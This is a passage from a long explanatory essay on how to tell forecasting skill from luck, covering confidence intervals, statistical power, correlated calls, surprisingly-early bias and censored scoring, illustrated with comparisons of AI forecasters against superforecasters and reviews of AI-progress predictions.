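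Dominus nevertheless argues that both p-values should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out these two entries weeks earlier. Both would also pass a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which has a threshold of 0.025. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human comparison group since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which FRI named because it was already ahead on market questions, and Dominus's test counted those questions again.

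### Matching people and beating the market

The dispute began in July 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi was the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

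A small sample can produce a high p-value even when two forecasters differ in skill, so a high p-value does not prove that they are equally good. FRI cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. It also noted that many of the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially, and it considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

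Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison were outdated and unrepresentative. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and updating little, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says they normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. It also objected that nobody had checked whether the leading AI systems were copying the market. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

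Copying alone probably doesn't explain Cassi's score, which was 5.7 points above the copied-price score. Alur and colleagues also showed that a system can do well without seeing the price. When they withheld the price, their forecaster's Brier score on the 76 ForecastBench market questions worsened from 0.075 to 0.085 but was still better than the market's.

Good Judgment's complaint about old human forecasts is harder to answer with ForecastBench data, but Metaculus has newer comparisons. It hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose the ten best bots using one set of questions and compared their combined forecast with that of ten professionals on 99 others. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points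 in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. These results support the claim that the best AI systems are now close to expert humans.

None of this shows that AI forecasters beat the market. A system can match superforecasters without improving on the market price, or vice versa. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* compared AI forecasters with people when it said in November 2026 that they "now equal or beat top human performance". A user who can already see a market price needs to know whether the forecaster adds anything to it.

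### Does correction hide real skill?

A strict correction can reject good forecasters. With 200 forecasters, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. A coin tosser gets ten out of ten with probability 0.001, so no record of ten calls can pass. With 20 calls, a forecaster whose true hit rate is 80% has an 80% chance of passing an uncorrected 5% test but only a 21% chance of passing the corrected one. With 50 calls, the chance of passing the corrected test rises to 81%.

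Dominus's analysis used 2,000 random draws, so the smallest p-value it could report was 0.0005. That is above the Bonferroni limit for 527 tests, so no entry could have passed that correction. This doesn't explain Cassi's failure, since its p-value was eight times that minimum. But some of the 527 may have been better even though none was significantly better. Gu and colleagues found that some models do clearly beat market prices on other questions.

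Testing forecasters on new questions answers the objection better than weakening the correction does. If the 15 forecasters with at least eight hits out of ten, about four of whom were skilled, answer ten new questions, about three of the skilled ones will get eight or more hits again, but probably no more than one of the coin tossers will. A forecaster who passes both rounds has an 83% chance of being skilled, up from 28% after the first round.

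A result can also fail to hold up on new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier claim that a language model had matched a human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. The model's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952, but only after a statistical adjustment applied to the model but not the crowd. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999. An informal check on a different set of questions did not reproduce the result.

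FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If their true advantage over the market is the 0.0173 seen so far, and their results vary as much as before, about 90 resolved market questions would give an 80% chance of confirming it at the 5% level. Finding the same advantage by searching 527 entries, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 300 questions per entry. If the true advantage is half as large, both numbers quadruple.

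## How many calls does it take to tell skill from luck?

Ten calls are usually too few to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, and even 500 are too few if the forecaster is right 55% of the time.

### The chance of eight hits out of ten

The coin tosser's 5.5% chance of at least eight hits comes from a simple count. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten hits and misses, 45 contain exactly eight hits, 10 contain nine and one contains ten, so

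P(at least 8 hits) = 56/1,024 = 5.5%

But the ten-call forecaster said "faster" nine times, and 70% of outcomes beat the consensus. Without skill, each "faster" call has a 70% chance of being right and the "slower" call has a 30% chance. There are two ways to get at least eight hits:

- the "slower" call is right (30%), and so are at least seven of the nine "faster" calls (46.3%)
- the "slower" call is wrong (70%), but at least eight of the nine "faster" calls are right (19.6%).

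The total is 0.3 × 0.463 + 0.7 × 0.196 = 0.276, or 28%. More than one in four forecasters with this mix of calls and no skill would do at least as well. (Drawing the questions from the pool of 50 without repeats lowers the figure slightly, to 26%.)

### A range for the true hit rate

A confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are compatible with a record. A 95% method should produce intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook formula, with p̂ for the observed hit rate and n for the number of calls, gives

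p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.80 ± 0.25

This interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. It also excludes 50%, although a coin gets at least eight or at most two hits 11% of the time. With ten calls from a coin, the nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 89.1% of the time, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. A few more calls don't reliably improve this figure, which is 85.4% for 12 calls, 95.1% for 17 and 90.4% for 18.

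The textbook formula fails partly because it computes the standard error from the observed hit rate, which is itself uncertain. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the record, with the standard error computed from p. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

- centre = (hits + z²/2) / (n + z²) = (8 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) = 0.717
- half-width = z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n) = 0.448 × 0.506 = 0.227

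The interval is 49% to 94%. It includes the coin's 50%, the no-skill rate of 66% and the 70% that "always faster" would get.

*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives a shortcut, which is to add two hits and two misses to the record and then use the textbook formula. A record of 8 out of 10 becomes 10 out of 14, and the interval is 48% to 95%.

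The "exact" interval, which uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation, is 44% to 97% here. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Agresti and Coull averaged the performance of all three methods over true rates from 0 to 100%.

| Number of calls | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
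| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Wilson interval is the better default for a short record, but it is less reliable when the true rate is very close to 0 or 100%. With ten calls and a true rate of 98.2%, it contains the true rate only 83.5% of the time, so the exact interval is safer for a forecaster who may be right almost every time.

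AI researchers have had the same argument about benchmark scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended publishing standard errors with the scores and calculating them by the textbook method, which works when a benchmark has thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested that method on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all the questions on a ten-question benchmark correctly, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

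### How many calls are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects real skill. A two-sided 5% test checks for both unusually good and unusually bad records, and allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction. With ten calls, a forecaster needs at least nine hits to pass such a test against a coin's 50% hit rate. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 60% passes 4.6% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 80% passes 38% of the time. If the 60% forecaster does pass, their record shows at least 90% hits, which overstates their true hit rate by at least 30 percentage points.

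To find the number of calls needed for 80% power, let p₀ be the no-skill rate and p₁ the forecaster's true hit rate:

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a no-skill rate of 50%, the results are:

| True hit rate | Independent calls needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Halving the forecaster's advantage roughly quadruples the number of calls needed to tell skill from luck. With 194 calls, the pass mark is 111 hits, or 57%. Coin flips would reach that mark about 2.5% of the time, and a forecaster who is right 60% of the time would reach it about 80% of the time. At ten calls a year, making that many calls would take about 19 years.

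A higher no-skill rate also makes skill harder to detect. In the ten-call example, the no-skill rate is 66%. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 80% would need 82 calls to show that they beat it, four times as many as if the no-skill rate were 50%.

Numbers like these are common in AI evaluation. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. Libraries for comparing language models, such as *evalci* (2026), can calculate how many questions are needed, including by simulation when the two models tend to miss the same questions.

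### Calls that are right or wrong together

These sample sizes assume the calls are independent. Calls on AI progress often aren't, because one model release can settle many questions at once. A forecaster who said "faster" on 20 benchmarks may really have made only one prediction, that the next big model would be good.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example from politics. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A good forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners. Forecasters who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had either excellent or terrible records, and those who picked the right candidate would have risen to the top of the rankings.

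Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. Let m be the number of calls in a group, such as those settled by the same release, and ρ the correlation between the results of any two calls in it. This is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the calls are always right or wrong together. Then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of calls / design effect

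For 20 calls settled by one release, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between calls, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 20 calls are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about three, independent ones. Adding more calls on the same release hardly helps, because their effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, here 3.3. If five releases had settled four calls each, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 20 calls would be equivalent to between ten and eleven independent ones. With groups of four, it would take about 369 calls to match 194 independent ones.

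This calculation assumes that all the calls in a group point the same way. If half of the 20 had been "slower", a surprisingly good model would have made some calls right and others wrong, and much of the shared luck would have cancelled out. StarMine's even split between expected beats and misses has the same advantage.

The correlation varies a great deal. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two AI benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template, and the correlation between such variants was about 0.74. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. On the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about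 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A scorer therefore has to estimate the correlation, and ten calls are too few for that, but the outcomes of the other 40 questions in the pool can help. If outcomes in the same quarter tended to fall on the same side of the consensus, calls in the same direction would tend to succeed or fail together. A simpler precaution is to give related questions less weight, as Metaculus did in its bot tournament at the end of 2024.

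### Resampling by release or by period

Resampling can show how much a hit rate depends on a few events, without a formula for the correlation:

1. Sort the calls into groups, one for each release or period.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the record, at random and with repeats allowed, keeping all the calls in each group together.
3. Compute the hit rate of the calls drawn.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

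Grouping calls by release works well when a new model pushes a score past the consensus. But if the score is still below the consensus at the deadline, no release decided the result. Grouping by quarter avoids this problem and captures slower influences, such as a shortage of chips.

Suppose five of the ten calls resolved in spring, three in summer and two in autumn, and only the two autumn calls were wrong. Of the 27 ways to draw three quarters with replacement, eight leave out autumn and give a hit rate of 100%, while one consists entirely of autumn and gives 0%. The 95% range is therefore 0% to 100%. Resampling the ten calls one at a time gives 50% to 100%, which is narrower only because it ignores the grouping by quarter.

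With so few groups, resampling can also produce intervals that are much too narrow. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. If the only group in a record is a good quarter, every resample is that quarter. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula for standard errors with grouped questions also fails in small samples, but that a Bayesian model of the groups worked.

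Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for ordinary accuracy on concentrated samples back to between 93% and 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing forecasters in several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods, so that an event like the 2024 election is unknown in only one of them.

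### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate combines the record with a prior, which is what a reader believed about the forecaster's hit rate before seeing the record. One simple way to express a prior is as imaginary calls. A sceptical reader might use 20 of them, centred on the no-skill rate of 66%, which makes 13.2 hits and 6.8 misses. Adding the real record gives

estimated hit rate = (13.2 + 8) / (20 + 10) = 0.71

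Shrinkage lowers the estimate of the forecaster's true hit rate from the observed 80% to 71%, five points above the no-skill rate of 66%. The 95% range is 54% to 85%. The ten calls raise the probability that the true hit rate is above 66% from about 52% to about 72%, which is mild evidence of skill.

The choice of prior matters a lot for ten calls and much less for 200.

| Prior | Estimate after 8 hits in 10 | Estimate after 160 hits in 200 |
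|---|---|---|
| 2 calls centred on 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 20 calls centred on 66% | 71% | 79% |
| 100 calls centred on 66% | 67% | 75% |
| 20 calls centred on 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first row is the uniform prior, which treats every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Bowyer and colleagues use it so that the data determine the result. They warn that more specific priors can give tighter intervals but are often arbitrary and can bias the answer. For forecasters, however, the uniform prior gives too much weight to very high hit rates. It makes a true hit rate above 90% as likely as one between 60% and 70%, which is implausible for anyone forecasting against a well-informed consensus.

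Readers deciding whether to rely on a forecaster can use whatever prior they believe. Forecasters advertising their own record shouldn't choose the prior, since they could pick the one in the last row of the table and keep their 80%. A site that ranks forecasters should announce one prior for everybody before the outcomes are known, and publish the hits and misses so that readers can apply their own prior.

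Another way to estimate the prior is from other forecasters' records. If everyone had a true hit rate of 66%, luck alone would give the hit rates in records of ten independent calls a standard deviation of 15 points. If the observed standard deviation is 18 points, true hit rates must also vary, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, which corresponds to a prior worth 20 calls. If the observed standard deviation is also 15 points, there is little sign that skill differs, and the prior should be much stronger.

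Metaculus handles short records more crudely, by ranking bots on total score instead of average score. In spring 2026, two bots with averages good enough for the top five finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. This protects the ranking from lucky short records, but it penalises a forecaster who abstains for good reasons. Shrinkage allows ranking by average without giving a lucky ten-call record too much credit.

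### What if the important calls are rare?

Some forecasters make only a few calls, on very important questions, and will never reach 200. They can fairly object that a test requiring that many could never assess them. The best response is to get more information from each call.

A scorer can measure how far the outcome landed from the consensus in the direction of the call, instead of just counting hits. Dividing this margin by the consensus's typical error makes different questions comparable. If the margins are normally distributed, about 122 calls are enough to detect a forecaster with a 60% hit rate, compared with 194 when counting hits. The scorer should first subtract the average margin across the pool, or a forecaster who always calls "faster" will look skilful whenever the consensus is too low. A few very large surprises can also make the average margin less reliable than a hit count.

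The size of each win can also change the conclusion. In the spring 2026 comparison, Metaculus's professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If the questions were independent, a fair coin would do that well less than 1% of the time, so someone counting only wins would conclude that the professionals were better. But many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average difference in score was small enough to be due to chance.

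**Stated probabilities.** Suppose half of a forecaster's calls have an 85% chance of being right and the other half 55%, for an average of 70%. Detecting this skill by counting hits takes 47 calls. If the forecaster states those probabilities and the scorer weights each call by how far its probability is from 50%, about 27 calls are enough.

Probabilities can also reveal overconfidence in a short record. A forecaster who gives four calls a 95% chance and six a 70% chance expects eight hits out of ten. If eight do hit, the hit rate matches that expectation, and two misses among the 70% calls would be unremarkable. But if both misses are among the 95% calls, the stated probabilities are suspect, because two or more misses there should happen only 1.4% of the time.

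Even forecasts given as probabilities need a long record to tell skill from luck. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulation in which a forecaster whose forecasts contained random errors beat one who knew the true probabilities in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports that even 100 questions revealed a significant difference less than half the time. One reader replied that a difference so hard to detect may be small. That is a good reason not to worry about the exact order of two strong forecasters, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a forecaster has any skill at all.

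Comparing the forecaster with the consensus on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some questions are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example of two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is a third.

If twenty forecasters use the same method and make ten calls each, their pooled 200 calls may be enough to show whether the method works, though not which of the twenty apply it best. The group's average can then serve as the centre of the prior for each member. But the forecasters need to answer different questions. If all twenty make the same ten calls, their 200 calls contain no more information than ten. If they answer the same ten questions but sometimes disagree, and the correlation between two forecasters' results on a question is 0.5, the 200 calls contain only about as much information as 19 independent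 calls.

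## Why do early results favour forecasts of fast progress?

A question such as "will an AI system do this by the end of 2028?" can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline has passed. Scoring only the resolved questions before then counts the events that came early and leaves out the questions still pending, a distortion called surprisingly-early bias.

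Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 AI milestones a 30% chance of happening within three years. If the yearly chance stays the same for milestones that haven't happened yet, each milestone's chance of happening in the first year is 1 − 0.7^(1/3), or about 11%.

| Time of scoring | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Share of resolved questions that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 11 | 0 | 100% |
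| After two years | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| After three years | 30 | 70 | 30% |

After one year, every question that has resolved has resolved yes, so the forecaster's 30% forecasts look too low. Their Brier score on those questions is 0.49, while somebody who said 90% every time scores 0.01. After three years, the scores are 0.21 and 0.57, so the forecaster who said 30% now has the better score.

The bias is harder to see when questions have different deadlines. If we add 100 milestones that each have a 30% chance of happening within one year, and 30 resolve "yes" and 70 "no", then 41 of the 111 questions resolved after a year have resolved "yes", or 37%. The forecaster looks slightly too cautious, although every forecast was correct.

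Directional calls have the same problem. Suppose the 50 questions in the ten-call example all asked whether a milestone would arrive before the same consensus date. On the day before that date, every resolved outcome would be "faster", so a scorer would count only the nine calls whose milestones had already arrived. As shown earlier, counting only those calls raises the forecaster's hit rate from 80% to 89%.

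The bias favours whoever predicted a change, even if they answered "no". For example, the question "Will people still beat AI at this game at the end of 2028?" can only resolve early as "no".

### A perfect forecaster who seems too cautious

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrates the effect with a simulated forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event. The simulation works like this:

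1. Create 100,000 independent events. The time of each follows a normal distribution, with a mean and spread drawn at random.
2. Give each event a random deadline.
3. Let the forecaster state the true probability that the event will happen by its deadline.
4. Stop the clock at ten points, from a tenth of the way through the period to the end. Each time, compare the forecasts with the outcomes known so far.

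At the first nine points, events happened more often than the forecaster had said, so the forecasts looked too low. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the end, when every deadline had passed.

Lehmann then looked for the bias in real data from Metaculus. The sample covered all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had a deadline after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They captured it in 2021.

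Including the 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. An increase was certain because Lehmann counts all 35 as events that happened. The size is also plausible. If about 30% of the other questions resolved "yes", adding 35 "yes" resolutions would raise the overall share by about 1.2 points. The shift is small compared with a 20-point gap between a hit rate and a coin flip, but it came from fewer than one question in 50, and AI milestones with deadlines years away could make up a much larger share of a record.

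If forecasters expect events too soon, the bias can also hide that error, because adding a few early events makes their forecasts look better than they are.

Tests of language models on past questions can have the same flaw. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates it with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used to test their GPT-4 system had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in another dataset. A model that knows when the test is taking place can work out these answers without forecasting.

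### Waiting for the deadline

The simplest remedy is to score questions only after their deadline has passed, even if they resolve earlier. A question with a 2028 deadline that resolved "yes" in 2025 is left out until 2028. In the mixed example above, this keeps the 100 one-year questions, 30% of which resolved "yes", and removes the 11 questions that resolved early. Lehmann notes that Metaculus makes this kind of adjustment in its public track record.

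The wait to score a full set of forecasts can be long. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the probabilities of large earthquakes in parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the Survey had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can score the full set until 2038.

If a scorer can't wait, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes just under 4% over the first 11, and the scorer can compare such figures with what happened in every area by 2019. This only works if the assumption is reasonable, which it often isn't for AI milestones, because a task that is impossible this year may be easy in two years.

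Lehmann's preferred solution is to ask forecasters for a distribution over dates. Suppose the forecaster in the first example had given each milestone an 11% chance of happening by the end of the first year, 21% by the end of the second and 30% by the end of the third. The first-year probabilities could be scored on all 100 milestones after one year. The forecaster would have expected 11 milestones to happen by then, and 11 did. A forecaster who had said 60% for the first year would already be clearly wrong.

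### Scoring dates while some events are pending

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate predictions of survival times while some patients are still alive. They call such data right-censored, meaning they know only that the event comes after a certain date. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) sets out a general method. The scorer converts the forecast into a forecast of what an observer would know by the cut-off, then applies an ordinary proper scoring rule. After one year, the three-year forecast above becomes "11% happened, 89% still pending".

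The logarithmic score shows why the pending events matter. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what was observed, and a higher score is better.

| Forecast for the first year | Each of the 11 that happened | Each of the 89 still pending | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | −2.21 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.87 |

The forecaster who said 60% looks much better on the events that happened, but the one who said 11% scores better over all 100. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this kind of score is proper for censored data under certain assumptions, and shows that several other common scores are not.

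Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, deal with the case where all questions share one cut-off. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which forecasts when a river will flood within the next seven days, and some rivers don't flood in that time. One of their scores extends the Brier score to dates:

score = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

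Here τ is the cut-off, F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and H(s) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it has not. The formula adds up the Brier scores for "has it happened yet?" at every moment until the cut-off. In a yearly version, a forecast that gives a milestone a probability of 0.11 by the end of the first year and 0.21 by the end of the second gets a penalty of 0.11² + 0.21² = 0.056 if the milestone is still pending after two years, and 0.11² + (0.21 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happened in the second year.

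Taggart and colleagues show that a scorer can fairly evaluate a forecast that gives only a median date. The scorer moves any forecast or outcome after the cut-off back to the cut-off, then measures the distance between forecast and outcome. If the cut-off is December 2026 and the milestone hasn't happened by then, a forecast of June 2026 so far has an error of six months and a forecast of 2028 has none.

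No comparable method exists for an expected date (the average over all possible dates). Two forecasters may agree on everything up to 2027 but disagree about whether slow cases will take until 2030 or 2100. Their expected dates will be far apart, and nothing that happens by 2027 can show which date is better.

The scoring rule matters even when all the dates are known. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. One forecaster made the best use of the available information, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early and with too much certainty. The proper scores ranked them correctly, but an improper score, which is just the probability density placed on the actual date, ranked the second forecaster first.

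### Forecasters who want their reward early

Surprisingly-early bias comes from the scorer's choice of questions, and excluding those that resolved early removes it. But forecasters may also change their forecasts because of the prospect of an early reward. Someone who says a war is likely this year will look insightful within months if it breaks out, whereas someone who says it is unlikely has to wait until the year ends.

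Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how far a forecaster would exaggerate. Let p be the believed probability that the event happens at all, e the part of p that falls in the early period, and r the extra value of an early reward, so that r = 0.5 makes it worth one and a half times a later one. Under the Brier score, the best forecast to report is

(p + er) / (1 + er)

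With p = 30%, e = 11% and r = 0.5, the forecaster does best by reporting 34%.

To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions about scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They removed questions with later deadlines to avoid surprisingly-early bias. When forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1%. The difference remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' own forecasts on the two kinds of question and balanced the topics. For events that happened 70% of the time, they estimated from a model that the average forecast was 70% if the event was scheduled and 79% if it was not.

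Forecasters might find it harder to imagine that nothing will happen, and Hoga and Lehmann concede that their data can't fully separate this bias from impatience. They favour impatience because a limited set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen showed the opposite error. These forecasters expected unscheduled events too often, but a scorer who looked only at early resolutions could have concluded the opposite.

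Metaculus already removes one incentive to exaggerate. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster's score is an average over the whole planned life of a question, and that any days left after an early resolution count as zero. Someone earning 60 points a day on a four-year question that resolves after one year gets 15 points. Without this rule, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and moving down later, because an early "yes" would leave only the high forecasts to be scored. The rule keeps the score proper, but forecasters still receive their points sooner when the event happens sooner.

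Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies:

- paying more for later results, which requires knowing how impatient each forecaster is
- asking about a fixed date and paying nobody until then
- removing rewards, which also removes a reason to be accurate
- correcting the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing how much people exaggerate.

They recommend the second for most purposes because it is simple, although it can't stop the public from praising an early success.

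### Metaculus questions about AI in 2021

Pending questions can greatly change the conclusion drawn from a set of forecasts. In 2021, for example, Metaculus had 41 questions about when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. Five of those six developments came before the date by which the crowd had given them only a 25% chance of happening. The seven resolved questions alone suggested that AI was progressing much faster than expected.

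The picture changes when all 41 questions are sorted by the chance the crowd had given of the event happening by then.

| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The crowd expected at least 5.75 events from the 11 questions in the last three rows, using the lowest probability in each range, and four happened. That suggests slightly slower progress than expected, although one of the pending questions arguably should have resolved already. The first row is hard to interpret because the crowd's expectation for those 30 questions could have been anywhere from almost zero to 7.5.

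Another 41 questions, all resolved, were about whether a development would happen by a given date. The crowd's median forecasts implied about 17.5 events, but only 11 happened. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. They probably weren't, since a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many of them together. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two outcomes, the chance rises to roughly 13%.

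The results are therefore weak evidence that the crowd expected too much. The record was also incomplete, because one person who had written many of the AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones but had not done so 18 months later. We can also infer little from these figures about recent forecasts, which Todd argues have mostly been too slow.

### Ten predictions for 2026, reviewed in August

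In January 2026, Cotra chose ten tasks and predicted whether AI would be able to do them by December 31. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed the predictions on August 13 on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
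| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

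AI had clearly done two of the tasks. The olympiad result is the cleanest because the contest took place in July, so a failure would have been visible as soon as a success. For most of the other tasks, one good example is enough for a "yes", but failing to find one doesn't establish a "no". For example, Cotra thought AI had all the components needed to organise a birthday party but knew of no case in which it had done so.

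Cotra's prediction about a mathematical paper shows how unclear wording can make an early score uncertain. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. However, several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. She decided that progress had exceeded her prediction in spirit, because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics rather than the writing.

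Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count of completed tasks can't confirm this. Her probabilities implied five completed tasks by the end of the year. If the chance of completing each task was constant over time, except for the olympiad in July, about 3.9 should have been complete by August 13. Two were clearly complete, or four if we count one probable and one ambiguous case. Progress 40% faster would have raised the expected number only to about 4.6, and ten tasks are too few to detect that difference. If AI improves during the year, more of the successes should come late, so four by August would be stronger evidence of fast progress.

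A score based only on resolved tasks would be more misleading. Both clear results were successes on tasks to which Cotra gave an 80% chance of success, so she would seem to have been too cautious. But of her 80% predictions, only the one about the olympiad could fail before the end of the year.

Cotra also mentions that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Even the final score in January will therefore be better evidence about well-defined tasks than about AI progress in general.

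Cotra had reviewed another of her forecasts much earlier, a median of 24 hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. She concluded that her forecast was much too low and now guessed over 100 hours. The revision was a sensible response to new evidence, but it was a new forecast and did not score the old one. The 12-hour estimate was still below the 15 hours to which she had given an 80% chance.

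### When it is safe to score early

Once an event happens, the "yes" is final, so an early event can count against someone who called it very unlikely. But if five independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, there is a 67% chance that at least one will, so a single event is not surprising.

A stricter check is to count every pending question as a "no". If more events have already happened than the forecaster expected by the final deadline, later results can only widen the gap. Suppose someone gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and three happen by 2026. If those forecasts were right, the chance of three or more happening by 2030 was 0.1%, so the forecasts were almost certainly too low. Cotra's ten tasks don't pass this check, because even the generous count of four is below the five she expected by December.

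An early score is also fair when the forecaster gave intermediate dates that have already passed. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion that June. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* counts this as behind schedule, because OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Because each prediction had its own date, the graders could tell whether progress was slower or faster than predicted without waiting for 2027.

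## How often has AI progress beaten the consensus forecast?

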